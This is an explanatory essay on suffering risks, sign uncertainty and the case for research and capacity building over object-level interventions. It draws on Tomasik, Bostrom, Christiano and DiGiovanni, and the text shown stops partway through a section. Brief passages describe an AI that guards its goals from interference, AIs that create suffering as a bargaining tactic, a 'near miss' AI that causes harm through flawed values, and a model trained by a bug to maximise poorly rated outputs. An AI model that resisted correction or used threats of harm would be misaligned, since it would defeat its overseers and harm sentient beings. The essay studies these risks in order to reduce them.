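# Research and capacity building as robust bets when it is unclear which actions reduce s-risks

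## S-risks, uncertain signs and the kinds of capacity

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. People who want to prevent such outcomes often cannot tell whether a given action would make them more or less likely. One response is to hold off on the action and build capacity in the meantime, meaning the knowledge, people, money and institutions that later action would need. Researchers disagree about whether this avoids the problem or only raises it again in another form.

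The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. Two organisations come up often. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, mainly by studying how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) studies a wider range of causes, including moral values and political institutions, and develops the philosophical case for giving suffering priority. CLR's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, is the standard statement of the idea of an s-risk.

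Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) counts suffering as astronomical only if it would exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. It therefore does not count factory farming as an s-risk, even though the meat industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020. So the candidates lie in the future, and most involve space settlement or vast numbers of digital minds (computer programs that can have experiences, if any can).

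Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

- **Incidental** s-risks are by-products of some other goal. An advanced AI might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict how other agents will behave, and the simulated minds might suffer.
- **Agential** s-risks come from someone who intends the harm, such as a sadistic dictator with the technology to stay in power indefinitely.
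- **Natural** s-risks need no powerful agent at all. If animals on many planets live with hunger, disease and predation as they do on Earth, that would be one.

Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has observed life beyond Earth. He also warns that the examples people can think of might be a small fraction of all s-risks. Medieval scholars, for example, could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb.

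### An example: widening the moral circle

Moral circle expansion is the effort to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, say a community's circle has expanded when the community gives more moral consideration to entities that it used to give less than full consideration. Ideally, they want the circle to include every being capable of good and bad experiences. Campaigns for farmed animals are a familiar example, and campaigns for digital minds may follow.

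This might reduce s-risks because, as Anthony DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), an s-risk can only happen if whoever holds most of the power in the long-term future is not motivated enough to prevent it. A civilisation that cared about simulated minds would have a reason to design its simulations without suffering, or not to run them. A civilisation that cared about wild animals might help those it found on other planets. The effect on agential s-risks is less consistent, because a sadist already knows that the victims suffer.

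Anthis and Paez add some evidence that concern for one group spreads to others. The antislavery campaigners William Wilberforce and George Thorndike Angell also helped to found early animal protection societies, and psychologists have found that people who are prejudiced against other races tend also to be prejudiced against other species. This evidence is only suggestive, since it consists of a few striking biographies and some correlations. Anthis and Paez also concede that the moral circle implied by people's choices, rather than their stated beliefs, seems to have narrowed if animals on factory farms are counted.

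Advocates of moral circle expansion have themselves described how it could go wrong. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (2018), Magnus Vinding ranks the project "among the most urgent and important missions before us" but argues that it could add to suffering, because people who care about a kind of being often want more of them to exist. He quotes Brian Tomasik's observation that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, where the animals also starve and get eaten. Concern for digital minds could likewise lead a civilisation to create as many happy ones as it can and to accept that some will be miserable.

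Vinding gives the example of a future with 10^30 beings who each live a hundred years, or 10^32 years of life in total. If their civilisation tolerates one day of the worst kind of suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness, or roughly one day in 3,650, it will permit more than 10^28 years of the worst suffering. Even if it were 10^15 times stricter, it would still permit more than 10,000 billion years. A civilisation with no concern for these beings might never have created them.

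There are other ways to cause harm. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, recommends expanding the moral circle but warns that clumsy advocacy could provoke a serious and possibly permanent backlash. He also notes that severe conflict involving altruistic movements is itself a possible source of s-risks. DiGiovanni describes a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in teaching an AI to care about sentient beings. Most goals that an AI could end up with have nothing to do with suffering, but this AI's goals would involve it, so a small error might lead the AI to cause suffering instead of preventing it. The more beings the AI was supposed to care about, the more it could hurt. A similar but harmless error occurred when OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model maximise them instead.

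Vinding still considers moral circle expansion "quite beneficial in expectation", though less reliably so than work that also deepens concern for suffering. This is a judgment about the average across possible outcomes, so moral circle expansion could still turn out to be harmful.

### Doubting the size and doubting the sign

The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

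EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a campaign to widen the moral circle works as intended with probability *p*, preventing 100 units of suffering, and otherwise backfires, adding 200. Its expected value is 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200, which is positive when *p* is above two thirds.

An advocate who is confident that *p* is 0.8 has good reason to run the campaign despite its one-in-five chance of doing harm, because its expected value is +40. If success might prevent anything from 100 to 1,000 units, the expected value lies between +40 and +760. An advocate who is unsure of the size of the benefit may therefore misjudge how much to spend on the campaign, but will not be wrong to favour it.

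Now suppose the advocate can only say that *p* lies between 0.5 and 0.8. With the original payoffs, the expected value ranges from −50 to +40, so the advocate can't tell whether to help the campaign or oppose it. This is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm in expectation. It is much worse than ordinary risk because putting more effort into the campaign may increase the expected harm.

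DiGiovanni makes a similar distinction in the forum discussion *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*. There, calling an intervention robust means that the verdict "positive in expectation" does not depend on arbitrary choices about how to allow for considerations that nobody has thought of yet. A robust intervention could still do harm, and the estimate of its value could still span a wide range. DiGiovanni's tentative pick for the clearest real case of a flipped sign is a small example of moral circle expansion. People who come to care about farmed animals may replace beef with chicken, which puts more animals on farms because a chicken yields far less meat than a cow. DiGiovanni guesses that many people thought cutting beef consumption was clearly good until they met this argument, and clearly bad afterwards.

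### Why s-risk work is especially exposed

Like many well-meant projects, work to reduce s-risks has uncertain side effects, but it differs in that each of the outcomes it aims to prevent is unlikely. 80,000 Hours guesses that futures worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. DiGiovanni says much the same of the worst s-risks.

For example, suppose that one particular s-risk has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and that moral circle advocacy cuts it by a tenth. Even that impressive result lowers the probability by only 1 in 10,000. If the same advocacy raises the probability of another, equally bad outcome by 2 in 10,000, through a backlash or a near miss, it does twice as much harm as good. Nobody can detect a shift of that size in the probability of something that has never happened. If the original risk were one in two, cutting it by a tenth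 would lower it by 500 in 10,000, and the same side effect would be negligible. Side effects on any one other s-risk will usually be small too, because that risk is also improbable, but there are many other s-risks, and an action as broad as changing a society's values affects many of them.

*Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, by DiGiovanni, distinguishes two kinds of robustness, using a framework credited to Anni Leskelä, another CLR researcher. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target in the intended direction would be good. It has implementation robustness if it moves the target in that direction without side effects that cancel the gain. Moral circle expansion is open to challenge on each of these points. Its outcome robustness is in doubt because, by Vinding's arithmetic, a wider circle might itself mean more suffering. Advocacy could also narrow the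 circle through the backlash Baumann describes. Even if advocacy did widen the circle, and a wider circle were good, the conflict it caused could do other harm. DiGiovanni warns that people easily check one of these conditions and forget the rest.

*S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), argues that human civilisation might prevent astronomical suffering as well as cause it, because humans could settle regions of space that a crueller alien civilisation would otherwise take. Preventing human extinction looks bad if one considers only the suffering humans might cause, but the suffering they might prevent counts in its favour. CRS regards better values and more cooperation as helpful either way. This supports moral circle expansion to the extent that it improves values, but whether it does is disputed.

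All of this is more troubling because people can't try things and see whether they reduce s-risks. An animal charity can count the hens that leave cages, but s-risk work has no such feedback, as Baumann notes, and many of the scenarios have no precedent.

### Lock-in events

One way to cope with an unpredictable future is to try to influence a nearer lock-in event, an event that fixes some feature of the far future so that later actors cannot change it. DiGiovanni's main example is the first AI that can outcompete other AIs and protect its goals from interference. Such an AI would judge every plan by its present goals, so it would tend to make sure that its successors kept them. Space settlement could have a similar effect, because civilisations separated by astronomical distances would find it very hard to coordinate afterwards.

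Focusing on lock-in is attractive because it requires predicting an action's effects only up to the lock-in event, not for millions of years afterwards. We must still know which locked-in futures contain more suffering, and DiGiovanni grants that this may be very hard. Anthis and Paez suggest that expanding the moral circle faster could matter because it changes the values humanity holds when lock-in happens. But if Vinding's worry is right, lock-in could just as well make permanent a moral circle that is wide but has too little concern for suffering.

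Lock-in also limits how long today's advocates have to act. Baumann observes that whether they can leave a task to their successors depends on whether a lock-in of values, or some other pivotal event, is coming soon.

### What counts as capacity

Moral circle expansion, when done to reduce s-risks, is an object-level intervention, meaning an action intended to change the risks themselves. Capacity building, which prepares for later action, may be the most important thing to do at present, Baumann suggests, given how little anyone knows about which interventions work. It takes several forms, and s-risk organisations already practise most of them.

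| Form of capacity | An example from s-risk work |
|---|---|
| Research | Detailed accounts of the risk factors for future suffering, for people who will know more but have less time to prepare |
| Trained people | CLR's Summer Research Fellowship |
| Money | The twelve months of reserves that CLR aims to hold |
| Institutions | A framework for governing space, agreed before large-scale settlement becomes possible |
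| Networks | CLR's working relationships with AI companies |

The examples of research and institutions come from DiGiovanni's guide and from Baumann. The fellowship and the reserves appear in CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). CLR's *2025 Plans* explains that CLR wants the networks in place beforehand because many of the technical interventions it finds promising would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community.

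DiGiovanni divides these forms of capacity by how much building them changes the world. High-footprint capacity changes the world just by growing, and includes movement building, broad advocacy of values, efforts to make civilisation wiser, and significant influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Its supporters expect the future to go better, by their own values, the more of its powerful agents share their goals. Examples of low-footprint capacity, which changes little else as it grows, are saving money, doing research but sharing it only selectively, and making selective connections with influential people who have very similar priorities. The reasoning behind it is more modest, namely that people should choose better later if they have more money and information, provided that getting them has not changed much else.

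Some rows of the table fall on both sides of the line. Which side research falls on depends on who gets to read it. CLR publishes its experiments on how language models acquire malicious personas, and OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on them. But CLR keeps private much of its work on when interventions against s-risks are safe to carry out. Networks also vary, from a few trusted contacts to a large public community.

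Moral circle expansion, a form of broad values advocacy, can also build capacity. A campaign for the moral standing of digital minds may aim to change how people treat those minds, and it may also recruit supporters whom later efforts will need. Recruiting them builds high-footprint capacity, and the campaign could provoke the backlash Baumann fears whatever its purpose. A researcher who spends two years studying whether such a campaign would backfire, and shows the results to a dozen colleagues, is building low-footprint capacity on the same subject.

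## The case that capacity keeps its value when the right intervention is unknown

Research on campaigns for digital minds helps those minds only if someone later uses the findings. Donors who save instead of giving, and organisations that train people before they know what those people should do, make the same kind of bet. Most of the writers who first defended this bet were writing about charity or the long-term future, so part of the question is how well their reasons apply to s-risks.

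### Verdicts that keep flipping

Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, recounts an argument with his younger self about seat belts. Safer belts are good because they prevent injuries. But the people they save go on eating meat, including more than a thousand chickens each over a lifetime, so perhaps safer belts are bad. Safer cars also lead to more driving and more parking lots, and fewer wild animals live short, painful lives on paved land, so perhaps the belts are good after all. But more driving also means more greenhouse gas, more political instability and worse prospects for compromise in the far future. At each step the younger Tomasik assumes that the effects he hasn't yet considered cancel out, then has to change his mind at the next step.

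In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if it would overturn one's conclusions about where to direct one's efforts. For example, a hiker may spend hours fine-tuning a route and then notice that the compass needle has come loose. A "deliberation ladder" is a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions.

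His main example is whether to fund nanotechnology:

1. Yes, because it could bring better medicine and clean energy.
2. No, because it could also bring new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Yes, because someone will develop it anyway, and it had better be someone responsible.
4. No, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave them less time to prepare.
5. Yes, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early will run for longer.

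Bostrom climbs a few more rungs and sees no reason to think that he has reached the top.

He suspects that people who care about total welfare across all of time meet far more of these reversals than people who just want a good life. Billions of people have tried to live well and seen how it went, but nobody has experience of civilisations that span galaxies, where most of what such an altruist cares about, including s-risks, may happen.

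### Leaving the question to better-informed people

Tomasik proposes leaving the hard questions to later generations, who will be better equipped to solve them. He compares an altruist acting on today's understanding to Socrates trying to determine whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could not have found out, but he could have encouraged people to think about intellectual questions in general, which might eventually have helped.

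Tomasik favours passing on cooperation, democracy, institutions that help people compromise, and philosophical reflection, along with projects that support these, such as career advice for altruists. He leaves out economic growth and most technology because they may speed up the risks as much as the safeguards. He thinks the biggest danger in his strategy is that future people will be intelligent but won't share our values, so he would rather promote wisdom than intelligence.

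Three of the tentative remedies at the end of Bostrom's talk concern capacity. He suggests that people avoid hasty actions they can't undo and invest in analysis to find the crucial considerations they have missed. He also suggests building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining powers than on the tendency to use them well. He calls this last idea vague and admits that a further crucial consideration could show it to be wrong. He doesn't think all useful work is safe, and suggests that a secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department may have made the world slightly worse in expectation by speeding up AI.

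Greater wisdom might be bad by the standards of people whose values most others don't share. Negative utilitarians, for example, think that reducing suffering matters above all, but most people, on becoming wiser, might still choose to spread life through space and accept the suffering that comes with it. Tomasik thinks that a wiser future is probably good even for negative utilitarians, because wiser people may feel more sympathy for the view, and those who still reject it should at least see the advantages of compromise. Democracy, he says, is better in expectation for everyone in it, including the minority, than a randomly chosen dictatorship. He concedes that his conclusion is "more tenuous" for people with unusual values. It is weaker still if the majority would gain nothing from a deal, because then only sympathy would protect the minority's interests.

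Baumann's idea of capacity is narrower. He wants compassionate people in the future to be better placed to reduce suffering, which means building a community that cares about the problem and understands it. He warns against focusing only on convincing as many people as possible. The community should also be stable, have healthy social norms, know the relevant people outside it and keep refining its ideas. He cites Vinding's argument that any altruistic project depends critically on reflection about fundamental values, so some of the research the community needs is moral philosophy. Such a community depends less on the goodwill of a majority with other priorities than Tomasik's wiser civilisation does, but it is also far smaller.

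Cluelessness means having no justified view on which of two actions has better overall consequences. DiGiovanni presents two possible ways around it, which are to equip future generations or to influence a lock-in event. Future people will have more information about whichever s-risks are approaching. But DiGiovanni adds that today's altruists would still have to identify what would help those people reduce s-risks, rather than hinder them or even enable them to make things worse.

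### Giving later and paying to learn

The computer scientist Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion about donations. In *The best reason to give later* (2013), he argues that donors will probably be able to identify better opportunities in the near future than any they can identify now. Researchers have rigorously assessed only a small fraction of charitable projects, and they have often found large gaps between the best and the worst that donors would have struggled to notice without detailed analysis. Christiano thinks that if a donor expects to find something ten times as effective within a decade, giving to today's favourite is only marginally better than wasting the money.

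Christiano argues that a single donor can wait and benefit from what others discover, but that if all donors stopped giving, most of the learning would stop too, because it comes from what people do and not from the passage of time. So he doesn't conclude that everyone should save. He would first fund the activities that teach donors the most, which can include object-level projects. In *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, he told Stafforini that he would hesitate to fund a global health programme unless it was a cost-effective way of learning about global health. Tomasik makes the related point that work done today can set an example, since studying how to reduce the suffering of wild animals may make people more cautious about taking wildlife to other planets.

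Christiano also answers arguments for giving sooner. One is that good deeds compound. He replies that a cash transfer to a poor family may earn a very high return at first, but as the benefits spread to more people, the return falls towards the growth rate of the world economy, which is lower than the return on investments. Another is that today's problems may disappear. He thinks today's problems have greater long-term consequences than those of 200 years ago, and he expects this trend to continue.

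The third reason, which he takes more seriously, is that well-informed donors may become more numerous and use up the best opportunities. But their spending can't grow faster than everyone else's for long. If they start with 0.1 percent of all philanthropic spending and their share grows by 20 percent a year, they will account for all of it within about 40 years.

The philosopher William MacAskill is less sure that waiting has no downside. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *When should an effective altruist donate?*, he tentatively thinks that opportunities to do good are getting worse, although people are getting better at recognising the best ones. He also warns that donors who wait may find their values have changed.

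Most of these arguments are about charities that donors already believe do good, though they are unsure how much. With s-risks, it can also be unclear whether an intervention helps or harms. This strengthens the case for waiting, because delaying a project with an expected value of zero gives up nothing in expectation, whereas delaying the purchase of bednets lets people catch malaria. But the analogy is also weaker, because researchers learned how much health charities differ in effectiveness by running trials and counting the results, and s-risk work has no such feedback.

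Christiano makes a more general version of the argument on his blog, *Rational Altruist*. He says that if we will probably have a chance at some point to influence the long-term future predictably, then building capacity today already has a predictable, though indirect, long-term effect. Someone building capacity doesn't have to know what the opportunity will be.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, apply the same idea to a whole society. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that no project aimed at the far future currently has a higher expected value than the best way of helping people today, but that with enough further information, at least one such project would very probably turn out to be much better. In that case, funding research could be far more valuable than any other option, as long as later governments or philanthropists paid attention to the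 results.

Alternatively, society could set up a sovereign wealth fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a government might misuse the fund in any given year. They think writing its mission into the constitution would reduce that risk, and that compound returns would make up for the remaining risk.

They conclude that anyone who thinks we can't influence the far future must show it is nearly certain that no effective action will ever become available and that no amount of research could discover one. This is a good reply to people who think that all our effects on the far future fade away. It is less effective against someone who thinks those effects are large but doesn't know whether they are good or bad, because saving and research might have such effects too.

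### The premises

The case for research and the case for money and people rest on different premises. The first is about the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. For s-risks it goes like this:

1. Nobody can currently tell whether any of the available object-level interventions does more good than harm in expectation.
2. Research can reveal the sign of some of them more reliably than a coin toss.
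3. The people who make the later decision will know the findings, act on them and still want to reduce s-risks.
4. The research costs less than its findings are worth, and it changes little else.

If all of these are true, research has a positive expected value even though no object-level intervention does.

The case for money, trained people and institutions is about option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more:

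5. At some point, people who want to reduce s-risks will know better which interventions help, whoever does the research.
6. They will achieve more if they have more money, people and institutions.
7. These resources will last until then, will suit whichever intervention turns out to be best, and will still serve the same aims.
8. It won't be too late to act.
9. Accumulating the resources changes little else.

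The case for building capacity could fail while the case for research holds, and vice versa. A fund might do very well without paying for any research, if time or other people's work revealed what to do. But it would be useless if a lock-in event came first, whereas a finding published before the event might still have influenced it. Some of each is necessary, because nobody can act on a finding without money or staff, and money doesn't help a movement choose what to do if it has learned nothing.

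Some resources meet premise 7 better than others. Money can pay for almost anything, but Christiano found in 2013 that it was not what research on priorities lacked most. He saw a serious shortage of people who had the right skills and weren't already committed to the work. Trained people take years to replace, and they are less flexible than money. For example, an expert in AI bargaining can't easily switch to space law.

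People also use option value to argue for preventing human extinction. In a version that DiGiovanni's guide credits to MacAskill, humanity can continue to reflect on morality if it survives, and may discover priorities that we would otherwise neglect. DiGiovanni counters that futures with s-risks tend to be ones in which typical human values have lost control. People who survive under a hostile AI have no option left to exercise. Similarly, a fund for reducing s-risks has option value only in futures where its managers, or someone with similar aims, can still influence what happens.

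### A worked example

Suppose an intervention is worth either +100 or −100, with equal probability. Its expected value is zero, so there is no reason to carry it out or oppose it. Now suppose a research team studies the intervention and correctly identifies whether its value is positive or negative with probability *q*, whichever it is. The team's funder goes ahead if the team concludes that the value is positive and otherwise does nothing.

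The intervention is good and the reading favourable with probability 0.5*q*. It is bad and the reading still favourable with probability 0.5(1 − *q*). The expected value of doing the research and following it is therefore

EV = 100 × 0.5*q* − 100 × 0.5(1 − *q*) = 100(*q* − 0.5)

With *q* at 0.7 this comes to 20, although the team will be wrong three times in ten. With *q* at 0.5 the research is no better than tossing a coin and its value is zero. Below that the value is negative, because the funder will go ahead more often when the intervention is harmful than when it is helpful. Even perfect research would be worth only 50, since half the time the right choice would be to do nothing.

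If the research uses up resources worth 5 units, or does 5 units of harm through side effects, *q* has to be above 0.55 for the research to be worth doing. A 40 percent chance that a lock-in event will make the findings useless reduces the 20 units to 12.

Resources are worth more when they are flexible. Suppose there are three such interventions, the team studies them all, the readings are independent, and the funder can afford only one intervention. The chance of at least one favourable reading is 1 − (1/2)³, or seven in eight. When *q* is 0.7, an intervention with a favourable reading is worth 40 in expectation. A funder who can pay for any of the three can therefore expect 7/8 × 40 = 35, compared with 20 for a funder who has committed to one in advance. The additional 15 is option value, which comes entirely from being able to choose after seeing the readings.

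Tomasik rejects the objection that this argument merely reflects risk aversion. Someone who only wanted to be sure of doing good could play chess with residents of a home for the elderly, he says, but that would not have the highest expected value. He favours broad preparation because he thinks concrete bets on the far future have an expected value close to zero. The funder in the example is not risk-averse at all and still prefers research, which supports his view.

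The argument depends entirely on *q*, however, and deliberation ladders are a reason to worry about it. If every new consideration reverses the last, more research only produces more reversals, and the answer depends on when the team stops. Tomasik's partial solution is to treat the considerations found so far as a sample of those still to come.

He illustrates this with a boy called Andrew, who dislikes needles and so scores giving blood at −1. Andrew then learns that it saves lives (+3), becomes a deep ecologist who thinks human activity is ruining the planet (−5), and comes to care about the individual animals that human activity kills (−2). Later he realises that human activity also reduces the number of wild animals that suffer (+10), and notices that giving blood takes time (−1). These five discoveries average +1, but the standard error, which measures how far that average might be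 off, is 2.6, so Andrew can say almost nothing about the next discovery. With a hundred discoveries of the same average and spread, the standard error would be about 0.6, and he could be fairly confident that further ones would also tend to be positive.

So research can make people more confident even about what they haven't discovered, provided that future considerations resemble past ones. Tomasik notes that they may not, because later discoveries might be larger if each has to undo everything before it. Vinding told him that the considerations probably depend on one another in deep and complex ways, and that almost our whole value system might be open to revision. Andrew's story supports Vinding, because two of the five discoveries were changes in Andrew's values, not new facts about blood donation.

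Experience doesn't settle the matter. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Christiano's reasons for expecting progress: hardly anyone had tried, the work so far suggested that the problem was hard but not impossible, and people have made headway on difficult subjects before. According to the essay, bednets and AI research were still at the top of everyone's list after nearly a decade, more from a lack of effort than a lack of answers. That may be right, but a low *q* would have produced much the same record.

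### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result behind the example, which is that free evidence never lowers a decision's expected value, as the decision-maker judges it beforehand.

Someone who has to choose without new evidence will pick the action with the highest expected value:

V₀ = maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here U(a) is the value of the outcome if the person takes action *a*. Someone who can first observe some evidence *e* will pick the best action for whatever *e* turns out to be. Before seeing it, that person can expect

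V₁ = E[maxₐ E[U(a) | e]]

For each possible result, the best action given that result is at least as good as any action fixed in advance. This also holds on average across all results, so V₁ is never less than V₀. V₁ is greater than V₀ if at least one possible result would lead the person to choose a different and better action; otherwise the two are equal and the evidence has no value.

This is consistent with the example, where research with *q* below 0.5 did harm, because Good's decision-maker knows how reliable the evidence is. A funder who knew that *q* was 0.4 would do the opposite of what the team advised and gain 10 units. The funder loses only by trusting a team that is worse than chance.

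There is an even simpler counterpart for money. People who receive more money without strings can always leave it unspent, so they should never expect to do worse by having it. Both results depend on some demanding conditions:

- The evidence or money is free, which means that getting it has no cost and no side effects on anything the decision-maker cares about.
- The decision-maker has precise beliefs, with a single probability for every possibility, and revises them by the rules of probability.
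- The person who learns is also the person who makes the later choice, with the same options as before and the same aims.

Each of the main objections to capacity building is that one of these assumptions fails. If the wrong people might use the research, or a growing movement might provoke opposition, capacity is not free. If nobody can justify a single probability that a campaign will backfire, beliefs are not precise, and Good's proof no longer applies. And if organisations change their aims as they grow, the people who make the later choice may have different goals.

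No real programme of s-risk research meets all the conditions. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk draws a salary, can at best give *q* a rough range, and may be writing for AI developers who have other priorities. The theorem is still useful because it implies that anyone who expects research to do more harm than good must be assuming that at least one condition fails. A small failure needn't matter much. In the example, costs and side effects of 5 units would still leave three quarters of the gain when *q* is 0.7. But the theorem doesn't show how large the failures are in s-risk research.

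### An altruist in 1800

Tomasik also imagines an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. This person knows nothing of most of modern economics, game theory, biology, cosmology or computer science, and would almost certainly fail to guess which specific issue would matter most centuries later. But the altruist might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom, and institutions that help everyone gain from cooperation would be important. Tomasik says that promoting these may have been close to the best thing anyone could do in 1800, and so may be among the best options today.

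Unlike the toy calculation, the example doesn't depend on an invented value for *q*. But Tomasik chose the altruist's priorities with hindsight, and some specific bets from the period look just as good. An altruist could have backed Edward Jenner, who published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798, or William Wilberforce, who was already campaigning against the slave trade, which the British Parliament banned in 1807. Tomasik allows for specific opportunities with unusually high leverage, but he doubts that people can often recognise them more than a few decades ahead.

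DiGiovanni's more fundamental reply is that the altruist's success is only weak evidence for promoting peace and reflection, because we can explain it by causes that may not operate on a larger scale. Over the past two centuries, human welfare has depended mainly on social and economic forces acting on creatures with human biology, so it isn't surprising that peace helped. The welfare of all sentient beings over cosmic time may depend on quite different things, such as how superintelligent AIs settle space. Nothing since 1800 has tested whether peace and reflection on Earth make that go better.

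DiGiovanni adds that how good the record looks depends on the goal. Modern philosophy did well by the standard of human welfare but was a disaster by the standard of saving immortal souls. Even setting souls aside, parts of the record are bad. Dictators reflected on ambitious philosophical ideas and took up utopian ideologies, and a stable civilisation made factory farming possible.

DiGiovanni disputes the argument that weak evidence is still better than none, saying that it could decide the matter only if all the other considerations cancelled out, and that we have no reason to think they do. Those considerations may be large, and nobody knows which way they point overall.

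The reply is especially damaging for people who worry about s-risks, because they usually count animal suffering. If animals count, it is doubtful that two centuries of greater stability and wealth reduced suffering even on Earth, and an altruist in 1800 would not have foreseen factory farming. DiGiovanni has shown that the success of peace and reflection is weak evidence about the far future, but not that they were bad bets. The example still supports the more modest claim that a person ignorant of nearly every relevant science can identify conditions that help later people pursue human goals.

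Peace, better institutions and a more reflective culture are also high-footprint forms of capacity, because they change the world as they spread. Tomasik's altruist could instead have put money in a trust, or studied a question privately and left the notes to a friend. Neither option would have required predicting how peace or philosophy affects a civilisation, but both would have required a successor who knew more, shared the altruist's goals and still had time to act.

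## The case that only some capacity is safe to build

Some people accept that capacity can keep its value but think much of it is dangerous to build. They worry that trained people, published findings and political influence can end up serving someone else's aims, in which case the original funders will have helped to fund harm. On this view, whether capacity building helps depends on what kind of capacity people build, who gets hold of it and how fast it grows.

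### How much misuse is too much

In the earlier example, research that was right 70 percent of the time was worth 20 units to a funder who followed it. Suppose now that, with probability *m*, someone turns the capacity to a harmful use worth −*L*. Its expected value is

EV = 20(1 − *m*) − *Lm*

which is zero when *m* = 20/(20 + *L*). If misuse does three times as much harm as proper use does good, *L* is 60 and the capacity breaks even at a 25 percent chance of misuse.

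Some capacity is wasted, for example when a trained researcher leaves to do something unrelated. If a share *w* is wasted, the break-even point falls to 20(1 − *w*)/(20 + *L*). Waste leaves less good to offset any misuse, though it can't make capacity harmful on its own.

| Harm from misuse (*L*) | Break-even *m*, nothing wasted | Break-even *m*, half wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 60 | 25% | 12.5% |
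| 180 | 10% | 5% |

Nobody knows *m* for a real programme. If it could be anywhere from 15 to 40 percent, and *L* is 60, the expected value could be anywhere from +8 to −12. We then can't tell whether capacity building would do more good than harm, which is the same uncertainty that made people turn to it from moral circle campaigns. Those who think only some capacity is safe want to build the kinds for which *m* or *L* is clearly small.

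### Trained people join other projects

The s-risk field is tiny compared with neighbouring fields. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, more than a thousand people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI by 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. The companies that build AI employ many more people and pay better. When an s-risk organisation trains a good researcher, AI safety organisations and AI companies might all want to hire that person.

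Ryan Kidd's career is a mild example. Kidd applied unsuccessfully to CLR and now directs MATS, a much larger programme that trains AI safety researchers. He lists the CLR application among the important influences on his career because it introduced him to ideas he later used at MATS. This may well have been good for everyone, but CLR had no control over the spread of its ideas into a field whose priorities it doesn't set.

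Kidd's account appears in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal, who works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that training programmes and student groups reliably change what people work on. In the team's 2023 survey of 329 people, 60 percent listed a programme or organisation funded by the team as one of the top four influences on their careers. Bergal warns that the results may be skewed, since some respondents came through those same organisations and all of them knew who was running the survey.

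The survey also can't tell us much about *m*. It covered people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it would have missed most of those who took the training and then left for something else. And if a retreat or a summer fellowship can redirect a career, a later job offer presumably can too. (Whether people keep their aims over many years is a further question, with its own evidence.)

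The best reply is that losing trained people to other work usually wastes their training rather than causing harm. A researcher who leaves to teach physics takes some training out of the field but does nothing to increase s-risks. MATS counts alumni who return to academia or industry as successes if they do more work relevant to AI alignment than before, or gain skills for later. Someone with s-risk training inside an AI company might be even more useful, because CLR expects many of its interventions to go through such companies. The reply is weakest when the new job is making AI more powerful.

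Trained people have option value because they are flexible, but that flexibility also makes them easy to poach. Training them so narrowly that nobody else would hire them isn't a good solution. In *The benefits of cause neutrality*, the Center for Reducing Suffering warns that a movement built around one cause may hold capital too specialised to redirect when the evidence changes.

### Research on worst cases reaches the wrong people

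An information hazard is a risk that true information will help someone to do harm. Research on s-risks seems prone to it, since describing how a catastrophe might happen can come close to describing how to cause one. For example, DiGiovanni explains that an AI in conflict with other AIs might create suffering as a bargaining tactic, even if no party to the conflict wants suffering for its own sake. An extortionist could use research on which threats would move a compassionate opponent.

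Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, has a similar problem. DiGiovanni points out that progress in alignment could help malevolent actors by giving them control over a powerful technology. A dictator, for example, could rely on an advanced AI to stay in power only if it followed orders.

But defenders often need the information more than attackers do. CLR studies surrogate goals, a way of making threats harmless. Developers would train an AI to care about some trivial event as much as it cares about the things it really values, so that extortionists could threaten the trivial event instead. Nobody would suffer if that threat were carried out. Extortionists can discover that threats work without reading any research, but developers are unlikely to think of surrogate goals on their own. Extortionists also have to know about the surrogate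 goal, or they will threaten the original target, so keeping the research secret would defeat its purpose.

The reply works less well for alignment, because whoever controls the AI can use the same technique. The hazard therefore differs between findings, and "research" is too broad a category to call safe or unsafe. DiGiovanni presents these dangers as possibilities, so it is hard to estimate *m* even roughly.

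### Growth dilutes aims and attracts hostility

By 2023 critics were accusing AI safety programmes of growing the field too fast. Kidd's *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) lists their complaints that the programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, fed talent into research that makes AI more capable, and filled the field with people who were naive or deferred too readily to their mentors.

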